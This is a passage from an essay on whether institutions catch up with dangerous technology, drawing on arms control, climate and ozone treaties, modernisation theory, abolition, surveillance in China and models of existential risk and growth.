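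The superpowers began to make large cuts to their nuclear arsenals in 1987, some under treaties and some by matching each other's voluntary reductions at the end of the Cold War. About 12,000 warheads remain, enough to kill hundreds of millions of people. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. Its expiry left the two largest arsenals without a binding limit, which shows that a successful rule can lapse while the danger remains.

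### Climate change

Fossil fuels have better substitutes than nuclear weapons do. The International Renewable Energy Agency reports that electricity from a typical new large solar plant cost about 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024. Each time the total number of solar panels ever made has doubled, their price has fallen by roughly a fifth, so ten doublings cut the price by about 90 per cent.

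Political decisions helped start this fall in the price of solar panels. From 2000, a German law guaranteed high prices for solar electricity and created a large market for panels. Chinese manufacturers later learned to make them very cheaply. German households paid for much of the early learning, and every country can now use the cheaper panels.

Projected warming has fallen since governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Some earlier projections exceeded 4°C, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that negotiators never adopted. UNEP now projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C. Part of the improvement is only apparent, because some of the earlier projections assumed people would burn far more coal than they have. Climate Action Tracker also finds that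 governments' collective progress has essentially stalled for five years.

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly less than in 2024. But the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) attributes the fall to uncertain figures for land use and notes that fossil-fuel emissions rose. UNEP considers it too late to avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Countries would have to emit 45 per cent less in 2035 than in 2025 to keep the peak below about 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Their new pledges, if kept, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent.

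The Paris Agreement obliges each country to submit a plan, but countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The United States left in January 2026. That November, governments met in Antalya for COP31, the annual UN climate conference, where decisions require consensus. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that a small group blocked any mention of fossil fuels, while a larger group rejected a text without one. The conference ended without an overall agreement, although governments settled 36 narrower matters, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

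### Why the ozone treaty worked

Scott Barrett explains the contrast by what each country gains from acting and how a treaty can change that. Suppose ten equal countries share an atmosphere, and each gains 5 whenever one of them cuts a pollutant. If the pollutant destroys ozone, the cut costs the country making it 2, so that country comes out 3 ahead even if nobody else acts.

Suppose the pollutant is a greenhouse gas and the cut costs each country 20. A country that acts alone loses 15, although the world gains 30. If all ten countries act, each receives 50 and pays 20, a net gain of 30. But a country that holds back while the other nine act receives 45 and pays nothing, so each country faces the same temptation as Bob and Sally.

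In 1988, the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion, mainly by preventing deaths from cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would have gained $1,373 billion by doing so. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the rich northern countries that used most of the chemicals also expected to suffer much of the damage. With climate change, the worst harm falls on poorer countries nearer the equator, which have emitted much less.

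Some countries had little to gain from protecting the ozone layer and could have made money by producing CFCs. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and financial help. It also restricted trade in the chemicals, and in products containing them, with countries that stayed outside. In the greenhouse-gas example, a similar restriction can give the remaining countries a reason to join once enough others have. Suppose staying out is worth 15 to a country, but it loses 2 for every member that refuses to trade with it. With seven members it loses only 14, so it stays out. With eight it would lose 16, so it joins.

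A threat to restrict trade also works only if countries outside the treaty believe it. Members of the Montreal Protocol could refuse CFC refrigerators at little cost, but making almost any product releases greenhouse gases, so a climate treaty would have to restrict far more trade. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may therefore lack credibility and legitimacy. The European Union is trying a limited version, a carbon border charge that has applied since January 2026 to imports such as steel, cement and fertiliser.

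The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty to set limits on greenhouse gases, had no comparable penalty. In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, Barrett (1998) found that its total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts cheaply, but doubted that it would deliver them. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target. Barrett thinks the Paris Agreement has a similar weakness, arguing in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that it gives countries no assurance that others will do their part.

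Barrett recommends breaking the climate problem into separate agreements, for example on individual gases. Governments have done this for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 they agreed to reduce HFCs through the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). This is good evidence for Barrett's approach, but the conditions were favourable. Governments already had a working treaty and fund, and relatively few companies make HFCs, whereas carbon dioxide comes from every part of the economy.

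Cheaper technology can make a treaty unnecessary, just as cheap feed could lead herders to take their cattle off Hardin's pasture without any rule. If better solar panels and batteries lowered the cost of the emissions cut in the example from 20 to 4, each country would gain 1 by acting alone. Clean steel, cement and aviation fuel generally still cost too much for a country to gain by switching to them alone.

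Barrett's account explains much less about lead. Each country's own benefit from a ban probably exceeded its cost all along, yet governments still waited decades. The obstacle was domestic, because a few companies made the profits while millions of people suffered harm they could not see. Getting governments to cooperate with each other is therefore only part of the problem.

### Whether treaties usually work

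Famous treaties may not be typical. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded, in the words of their title, that "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". Hoffman writes on the Democracy Without Borders website that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations of treaties' effects. They then combined the results of the 82 stronger ones.

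Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement showed potential to make these other treaties more effective. Monitoring and permanent secretariats made no clear difference by themselves. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, therefore advise governments to consider enforcement mechanisms. The finding fits Barrett's theory, but it comes from comparing existing treaties rather than from experiments, and negotiators may find it easier to include penalties when countries already intend to comply.

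The method also works less well for the treaties that matter most here. Researchers usually estimate a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, or the same country before and after it joined. Every country joined the Montreal Protocol, so there are no non-members to compare. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports a surprising result from the study, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour. But almost every country joined that treaty within about six years, so anything else that changed then could distort the estimate.

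Researchers can count exports much more easily than wars that did not happen, which may make trade treaties look better by comparison. They have also evaluated only a tiny share of the world's 250,000 or so treaties. The study is a good reason not to expect a new treaty to work just because governments have signed it, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that a well-designed treaty with strong penalties would succeed.

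### What survivors can learn

The historical record has another possible bias, which also weakened Simon's argument from past survival. An investor who looks only at companies that still exist will think business is safer than it is, because the bankrupt ones are missing. Similarly, if humanity had destroyed itself, no one would be left to ask how well institutions cope with dangerous technology.

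In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply this idea to natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. They argue that people who rely on past frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that leave no observers. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe. Suppose a disaster strikes fifty of a hundred inhabited planets and kills everyone on forty-five of them. Of the fifty-five planets that are still inhabited, only five show signs of the disaster, so observers would find it in 9 per cent of their histories, although it struck half of all the planets.

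In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this biases the estimates. He accepts that nobody could discover such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this resembles ordinary survivorship bias. An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports his view. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to think they missed on purpose, because he would probably be dead if they had aimed at him.

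The example of the hundred planets illustrates the disagreement. Suppose someone on a planet with no trace of a disaster wonders whether disasters are as common as in the example or never happen. If she takes her survival for granted, the probability of a clean history is 91 per cent in the dangerous case and 100 per cent in the safe one, so her clean history is almost no evidence of safety. If she counts her survival as evidence, the probability of being alive with a clean history is 50 per cent in the dangerous case and still 100 per cent in the safe one, so her situation is twice as likely if disasters never happen. Leslie's example of the prisoner suggests that she should count her survival, but philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, especially if the universe contains so many planets that some are bound to survive.

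This dispute matters less for the four historical cases than it may seem. Ozone loss, lead and the warming so far left plenty of people to record the damage. Even a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left nine-tenths alive to record it, so the absence of such a war is nearly unbiased evidence. The larger problem is that the record is short. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945 would be 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would be about 8 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it is too short to establish that the risk is low.

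Near misses add some evidence, because people survive to describe them. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him. In 1979 American officers briefly thought a massive Soviet attack was under way because someone had run a training program on the warning system. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled five incoming missiles after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm.

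How alarming these events are depends on how close each came to war, which historians can only guess. Suppose there have been ten comparable incidents. If each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all. If each had a 10 per cent chance of causing one, humanity's chance of surviving them all was only 35 per cent. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand, and who counts survival as evidence, should now give the safer one a probability of about 72 per cent. That still leaves a large chance that institutions were mostly lucky. Petrov's superiors might have caught the error if he had not, so the number of incidents alone doesn't show how well the safeguards worked. Governments may also have kept other incidents secret.

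### When institutions catch up

In the ozone case, the evidence was clear, the industry was small, substitutes were available or nearly so, and the countries that had to act first stood to benefit greatly. Lead had good substitutes too, but its producers controlled much of the research. Climate change has clear evidence and increasingly cheap substitutes, but the costs fall on almost every industry and much of the benefit goes to other countries. With nuclear weapons, everyone understood the danger immediately, but no country could safely disarm alone. Institutions seem to catch up when someone can show the harm, a substitute makes the change affordable, and the people who must act gain by acting or lose by refusing. Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially when they are remembered because the dangers were large.

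The ozone case also involved luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, noted that bromine destroys ozone much more effectively than chlorine. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he thought, severe ozone loss would have occurred worldwide in the 1970s, before scientists understood the chemistry. An equally quick response from the same institutions might then have come too late.

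Governments dealt with most of these dangers only after people had begun to suffer from them, which would be too late with one of Bostrom's black balls. They have occasionally acted earlier, as in 1995, when they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. Armies gave up little by accepting that ban, because they had many other weapons.

Mirror bacteria will provide another test. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In 2024, 38 scientists warned that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, though they thought nobody could make them for at least a decade. A ban that held until then would be evidence that institutions can act on a warning alone, but it would be an easy success as long as few people stood to profit from breaking it.

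Reflecting sunlight to cool the earth would be a harder test. A single large country could probably afford to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and might gain from it even if rainfall changed elsewhere. Other countries would have to restrain it rather than persuade it to contribute, and if it was already suffering from extreme heat, they would have no cheap substitute to offer. If governments agreed on who may decide whether to spray, and a country that wanted to start obeyed the decision, they would have controlled a dangerous technology under much less favourable conditions than in Montreal.

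## Does material progress bring better institutions?

In the loop that Simon and Pinker describe, people build fairer and more capable institutions as they grow richer and learn more, which gives optimists a reason to expect future governments to do better than past ones. If this happens reliably, economic growth will bring much of the social improvement that conditional optimism requires. Otherwise, people will have to achieve each improvement separately.

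### Wealth and democracy

The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset gave modernisation theory its classic form in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). He argued that industry, cities, wealth and schooling tend to grow together, and that they make a country more likely to become a democracy and remain one. He thought that people with secure incomes have less reason to support extremists, and that educated people are more tolerant of their opponents. He was describing a tendency, so a poor democracy such as India doesn't refute his argument.

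Rich countries are more often democratic. Przeworski and Limongi's *Modernization* (1997) gives two possible explanations. Wealth might turn dictatorships into democracies, or it might only keep democracies alive once they exist. To illustrate the second, suppose a fifth of all dictatorships become democracies each decade, however rich they are, while half of the poor democracies collapse each decade and none of the rich ones do. If every country starts as a dictatorship, 67 per cent of the rich countries will be democracies after fifty years, compared with 29 per cent of the poor ones, even though wealth has no effect on whether a dictatorship becomes a democracy.

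Przeworski and Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and concluded that wealth mainly helps existing democracies survive. A democracy with an income below $1,000 per person could expect to last about eight years. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1975, which had an income of $6,055 per person in 1985 dollars. But they found no level of income at which dictatorships predictably became democracies.

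Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied in 2003 that starting the analysis in 1950 was misleading. Many of the countries that grew rich before then had already become democracies, so the rich dictatorships that remained were unusually resistant to democratization. When they added data going back to the nineteenth century, dictatorships did become democracies more often as they developed.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues made a more damaging criticism in *Income and Democracy* (2008). The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the two countries also differ in their history, religion and colonial past, any of which might explain both differences. Acemoglu and his colleagues therefore used a method called fixed effects, which gives each country its own baseline so that only changes within countries count. If incomes doubled in both countries while Colombia's democracy score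 stayed at 0.5 and the American score stayed at 1, the richer country would still be more democratic, but neither would have become more democratic as it grew richer. Separate baselines for each year remove changes that affected the whole world, such as the end of the Cold War.

The economists applied this method to 150 countries between 1960 and 2000. Without the country baselines, a 10 per cent rise in income was associated with a democracy score about 0.007 higher five years later, on a scale from 0 to 1. Including the baselines reduced the figure to 0.001, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. There was also no link between income and democracy in a smaller set of countries over the whole twentieth century.

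The countries that have become most democratic since 1500 have also grown the most. Acemoglu and colleagues think a few turning points, such as the form that colonial rule took, set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy and others on a path to neither. They acknowledge that higher income might instead make countries more democratic, but very slowly. Fixed effects, which control for permanent differences between countries, can't easily settle this, because a cause that takes centuries to act looks much like a permanent difference.

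### Waiting for the dictator to leave

In *Economic Development and Democracy* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman kept the fixed effects but examined longer periods. He compares a dictatorship with an income of $10,000 per person to one with $1,000. The richer one is only 1.5 percentage points more likely to introduce competitive elections within a year, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but 69 points more likely to do so within twenty years. For full liberal democracy, with independent courts and firm limits on the government, the twenty-year difference is 23 points and much less certain.

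In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2015) explains the delay by what happens when rulers leave. He found that growth helps a dictator stay in power in the short run, but richer countries tend to become democracies once the dictator has died or lost office. Spain, as described on the political science site Good Authority, is a good example. Incomes rose steadily under Francisco Franco while the country's democracy score hardly moved. He died in 1975, and Spain became a democracy within a few years.

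According to Treisman, as of 2016 the only countries that had ever exceeded an income of about $25,000 per person were democracies, dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. China was then below $15,000, a level at which dictatorship is still common. Its income has grown a good deal since, so China will be an important test of his theory.

Other researchers disagree about whether income does more for democracy in poor or richer countries. *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy* (Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) argues that when wages rise, very poor people work more and protest less, while people whose basic needs are met demand more rights. Using data from 1960 to 2010, it finds that growth weakened political rights in poor countries and strengthened them in richer ones. A straight line fitted to all the countries shows no effect, which could explain the 2008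 result. But *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix, 2011) found that income did less for democracy as countries grew richer, and made no further difference in those that were already developed. Both findings support modernisation theory, but they lead to conflicting predictions about how growth would affect democracy in a particular country.

### Democracy in retreat

World income per person has roughly doubled since 1978. But according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the level of democracy the average person lives under is back where it was that year. The report uses data from V-Dem, a project that asks thousands of experts to rate each country's elections, courts, legislature and civil liberties. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Between 2005 and 2025, the share of the world's people living in autocracies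 rose from 50 to 74 per cent. The number of countries becoming more autocratic rose from 12 to 44, while the number becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18.

The size of the decline in democracy depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, democracy has fallen by 10 per cent since its peak in 2012. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 per cent since 2003, partly because India has become less democratic. If they are weighted by the size of their economies, it has fallen by 36 per cent since 2000. Part of this last decline would have happened even if no country had changed its politics, because China's share of the world economy grew. China's growth is also awkward for modernisation theory, since so much of the century's growth has taken place under a one-party government.

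Expert ratings may also exaggerate the decline if experts have become gloomier. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at facts anyone can check, such as how often rulers lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. But a leader can weaken courts and newspapers for years before losing or cancelling an election, so their measures may miss the early stages of a decline.

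The United States is the hardest case for the idea that wealth protects democracy. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than fifty years. They estimate that Congress's ability to check the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century, although elections remained largely unaffected. Przeworski and Limongi asked only whether a democracy had ended, so by their test American democracy has not failed. Hungary is a clearer exception to their pattern. V-Dem's researchers classed it as an autocracy from 2018, when it was about twice as rich as Argentina had been in 1975. Wealth seems to protect democracies well against military coups, but less well against elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their own power.

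The American decline may affect other countries too. Boix found that democracy spreads most when the dominant powers are democratic, as they were after the Cold War, and least when they are authoritarian. So some of the link between growth and democracy in older data may have depended on which countries were strongest at the time.

### Why Britain abolished slavery

A country can have an elected parliament and still treat people terribly. Britain in the eighteenth century had newspapers, a powerful legislature and a growing economy, and its ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other country. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Slavery had existed in most large societies for thousands of years, so its abolition is probably the most important case for anyone who thinks material progress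 brings moral progress.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that slavery had helped to pay for British industry, and that Britain turned against it once the sugar colonies were in decline and industrialists wanted free trade. He thought moral campaigners mattered, but that they won when they did because slavery was no longer profitable.

Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977), showing that the sugar colonies were not in decline before 1807. They accounted for a larger share of British trade than they had a generation earlier, and Britain had just captured fertile new territory where planters wanted more slaves. Abolition was also expensive. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual budget, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann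 and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years.

Drescher credits a mass movement, in which nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792 and many families gave up sugar. Economic growth did help the campaigners organise. One of the first large petitions came from Manchester, a booming cotton town, and the campaign relied on cheap print, good roads and provincial newspapers. The historian Thomas Haskell suggested that long-distance trade also taught merchants to see how their actions affected distant strangers, and that they might therefore have begun to feel responsible for the people who grew their sugar.

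The Netherlands is a problem for both suggestions. The Dutch were rich and literate and had traded across oceans for two centuries, but they produced no comparable movement. They freed the slaves in their Caribbean colonies only in 1863 and made most of them work under contract for another ten years. Wealth and printing presses evidently helped reformers but did not ensure that a reform movement would form.

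Christopher Leslie Brown asks in *Moral Capital* (2006) why British people began to campaign against slavery in the 1780s, when many had called it wrong for decades without trying to end it. He thinks the American Revolution prompted the change. During the quarrel, Britons mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and Americans replied that Britain ran the slave trade. After Britain lost the war, some Britons took up abolition partly to restore the nation's moral reputation, and some religious reformers did so partly to win respect for their wider cause. Brown also points out that if the colonies had stayed in the empire, planters in Virginia, South Carolina and Jamaica could have opposed abolition together.

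In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues more broadly that abolition was contingent, meaning that it could easily have failed to happen even in a world that industrialised as ours did. The early campaign depended heavily on the Quakers, a small religious group, and many other countries gave up slavery under British pressure. Modern industry did not make forced labour obsolete either. In 1944 about a quarter of Germany's workforce were prisoners or foreign workers, and most of the foreign workers were forced.

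Several other abolitions count against MacAskill's view. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, in 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue began the revolution that created Haiti, and in 1792 Denmark decided to end its slave trade. So many attacks on slavery within a few decades may have had a common cause, and another movement might have succeeded if the British one had failed. But the people involved read the same books and followed the same revolutions, so their decisions were not independent. It would be much better evidence if a separate civilisation had industrialised and then abolished slavery by itself, but there is no such case.

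The Dutch case and the spread of slavery across the American South make it hard to believe that growth alone would have ended slavery nearly as soon as it actually ended. It is less clear whether growth alone would have ended it eventually. Even a century's delay would have been a catastrophe for the millions of people who would have lived and died enslaved in the meantime.

### Washing machines and women's work

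Household appliances link technology to social change more directly. In 1890 only 24 per cent of American homes had running water. The average household carried about 9,000 gallons of water and seven tons of coal a year. In the 1940s, researchers timed a farmer's wife, Mrs Verett, before and after she got electrical equipment. The time she took to wash a load of laundry fell from about four hours to 41 minutes, and the time to iron it from four and a half hours to an hour and three-quarters.

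Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, argue that household appliances helped married women to take paid jobs. In their model, each family decides whether to buy appliances now or wait for lower prices, and whether the wife should take a job. When they fed in the historical fall in appliance prices and the rise in women's pay relative to men's, the share of married women in paid work rose by 51 percentage points over the century. Cheaper appliances alone produce 28 points of this rise, and the narrower pay gap alone produces 10. The other 13 come from the two together, because better pay makes more difference to a woman who has time to earn it.

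This is a simulation, so it shows only that appliances could have had such an effect. Greenwood and colleagues leave out changing social norms and the shift from heavy labour to office work, though they accept that both may have mattered. Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* describes the rival view that these changes brought women into work. If so, some families may have bought washing machines because wives already had jobs.

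The size of the time saving is also in doubt. Greenwood and colleagues use figures showing that housework fell from 58 hours a week per household in 1900 to 18 in 1975. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated that women of working age saved only about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965. Families who got washing machines began to expect cleaner clothes, and middle-class women took over work that servants had once done.

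More recent evidence from a poorer country fits the appliance theory. *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez, 2025) found that more people in Peru joined the workforce as imported appliances became cheaper. But saving time on housework does little to help women into work if employers refuse to hire them. In 1942 most American school boards would not employ married women as teachers. In Saudi Arabia, families could afford appliances for decades while fewer than one woman in five worked. The proportion rose to about a third within roughly five years after the government began to relax its restrictions on women in 2017, although cuts in state benefits also gave families a reason to seek a second income.

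### When technology strengthens autocrats

Saudi rulers could lift those restrictions by decree, and they could restore them the same way. Women who had campaigned for the right to drive went to prison at about the time the government granted it. Technology can help such governments stay in power. Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested this in *AI-tocracy* (2023) by studying facial recognition in China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, almost three million government purchasing contracts, and the records of 7,837 firms that made facial-recognition software.

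Local police bought more of this software after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation. It was harder to find out whether the software then prevented protests, because troubled places buy more of it, and a simple comparison might make surveillance look like the cause of unrest. The economists got round this by using the weather. People are less likely to gather in a thunderstorm, for instance, and the police can't control when storms come. If the software works, weather that suits protest should lead to fewer protests in places that already have more of it than in places with less.

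They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Facial-recognition software bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run places buying new technology and having fewer protests.

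The police contracts also helped the firms. Within two years of its first contract from a police force in a troubled area, a firm had produced about ten more programs, an increase of 49 per cent. Many were for commercial customers, and firms became three times as likely to start exporting. A dictator has a strong reason to pay for technology that strengthens the police, although Acemoglu and Robinson expect dictators to obstruct new technology because it may strengthen their rivals.

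The evidence on unrest is weaker than the evidence on innovation. In the simplest version of the analysis, the effect on protests falls just short of statistical significance, though it is significant once Beraja and colleagues allow for differences in population. They also counted protests from news reports, so a place that became better at hiding protests would look calmer than it was. They don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite the cameras, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks.

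Researchers have found that two other inventions, social media and mobile internet, supported protest movements in many countries, much as Condorcet hoped printing would. But if Treisman is right that democracy usually comes when a dictator leaves, even a modest improvement in surveillance might keep a new ruler in power through the few dangerous years when a rich dictatorship would otherwise have become democratic.

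### The environmental Kuznets curve

In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found a similar pattern for pollution in the early 1990s, and economists named it the environmental Kuznets curve. Most of the air and river pollutants they studied began to decline before a country reached an income of $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars. Some people concluded that the best way for a country to clean up its environment was to get rich.

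Some environmental problems ease as countries grow richer, while others worsen. In a 1992 study for the World Bank, Nemat Shafik and Sushenjoy Bandyopadhyay found that the share of people without clean water and sanitation fell steadily as incomes rose. Sulphur dioxide and smoke in cities rose at first and then fell, while household rubbish and carbon dioxide per person kept rising. People who pay for clean water protect their own families, and a city that cleans its air gets most of the benefit. The benefit of cutting carbon dioxide is spread across the whole world, so even very rich countries have reason to free ride.

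Pollution can fall during growth because an economy makes different things or because it makes the same things more cleanly. Suppose output doubles while the share that comes from dirty industries drops from 40 to 30 per cent, and those industries halve their pollution per unit of output. Total pollution then falls to three-quarters of what it was (2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75). If the country had moved its steelworks abroad, some of that reduction would be pollution shifted to other countries.

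Air pollution from American factories fell by about 60 per cent between 1990 and 2008 while their output grew. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found that factories mostly kept making the same kinds of goods but made them more cleanly, and that stricter regulation explained most of the decline. Rising productivity and foreign competition explained little of it.

Optimists can answer that Americans demanded those rules because they had become rich enough to care about clean air. Grossman and Krueger thought that growth reduces pollution mainly by leading people to demand stricter rules, and that this process is not automatic. But income does not determine when a country adopts such rules. China's sulphur dioxide emissions peaked around 2006, when Chinese people were much poorer than Americans had been at the American peak in the 1970s. Emissions then fell by more than two-thirds in about a decade,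 after the government made power stations install equipment to remove the gas. India has also grown quickly, yet in 2025 its government exempted most coal power stations from a similar requirement.

China could act early partly because other countries had already invented the equipment, so technology was partly responsible. The case also shows that a government can protect the environment without becoming more democratic. Different institutions may improve for different reasons, and improving one need not improve the others.

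The curve is a poor guide to pollutants that have not yet peaked. In 1995 Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Thomas Selden tried to predict the income at which carbon dioxide emissions per person would start to fall. One version of their calculation gave about $35,000 and another more than $8 million. Even for sulphur dioxide, William Harbaugh and two colleagues found in 2002 that the shape of the curve changed when they corrected the data and added more cities. Economists who propose a similar curve for existential risk therefore need to explain who would make the risk fall, and why they would do it in time.

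### Believing that progress is inevitable

People who expect wealth to bring justice may do less to achieve it. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2026) warns in *The Perils of Believing in Progress* that few people will work for progress that seems either impossible or inevitable. He thinks injustice is a permanent part of political life, and argues that when people imagine it away, they tend to give it respectable names and leave it unchanged.

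For years, listeners have told Levy that his view is demoralising. They say people will give up unless they believe, in the words Martin Luther King made famous, that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. Some of these listeners don't believe it themselves. Danaher argues for optimism on similar grounds, though he wants people to believe that their own efforts can succeed, which is compatible with thinking they might fail.

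The founding of the United States illustrates the danger Levy describes. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut argued against interfering with the slave trade. He said poor labourers would become so plentiful that nobody would need slaves, and that slavery "in time will not be a speck in our country". Ellsworth also wanted to keep the southern states in the union, so his forecast may have been partly an excuse. But it made delay sound harmless by predicting that economic growth would end slavery. Seven years later, Whitney patented the cotton gin, which made slavery more profitable.

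King did not think that justice would come by itself either. In 1963 he wrote from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, to white clergymen who had called his protests untimely. He told them that "human progress never rolls in on wheels of inevitability" and that waiting for time to cure injustice gives its defenders time to prepare.

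## Does faster progress make survival more or less likely?

Some economists think growth will eventually make humanity safer. They suggest that existential risk may follow a Kuznets curve like the one for sulphur dioxide, rising as technology becomes more dangerous and falling once people are rich enough to pay for protection. Aschenbrenner (2019) set out the idea in *Existential Risk and Growth*. He and the economist Philip Trammell later reworked it in a paper with the same title (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). They conclude that people who want humanity to survive should usually want faster technological progress, even though it brings dangerous inventions sooner.

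### Adding up the danger

Their argument starts from the hazard rate, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. They count only catastrophes that people cause, because natural ones are so rare. They cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

Even a small hazard rate is deadly if it never falls. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving ten thousand. The general formula is

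probability of survival = exp(−total hazard),

where the total hazard is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years. If the rate starts at 0.1 per cent but halves every century, the total comes to only 0.14 however far ahead we count, and humanity has an 87 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

A long future is therefore possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough. Anyone who thinks the risk is high today but still hopes for a long future has to believe in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that ends in lasting safety.

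### Getting through the dangerous period faster

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total hazard is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If technology develops twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Acceleration shortens the dangerous stage but also makes it begin sooner, so people living at its start might think the acceleration was a mistake.

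Stopping progress is the worst choice in this model, since the hazard rate then stays above zero for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation of the past century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

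If advanced technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress, but speed can greatly affect when it happens. A civilisation that stops at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year lasts a thousand years on average, while one that advances quickly to a permanent rate of 1 per cent lasts only a hundred. The case for speed therefore depends on the hope that technology will eventually become safe, which this model gives no reason to expect.

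Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that people speed up all technologies equally, including vaccines and the tools for engineering germs. They accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the dangerous tools might reduce pandemic risk more than any general change of pace. Their result is therefore compatible with differential technological development, which is about the order in which technologies are invented.

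### Why a richer society buys more safety

To explain why the hazard rate might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can trade consumption for safety. The hazard rate becomes

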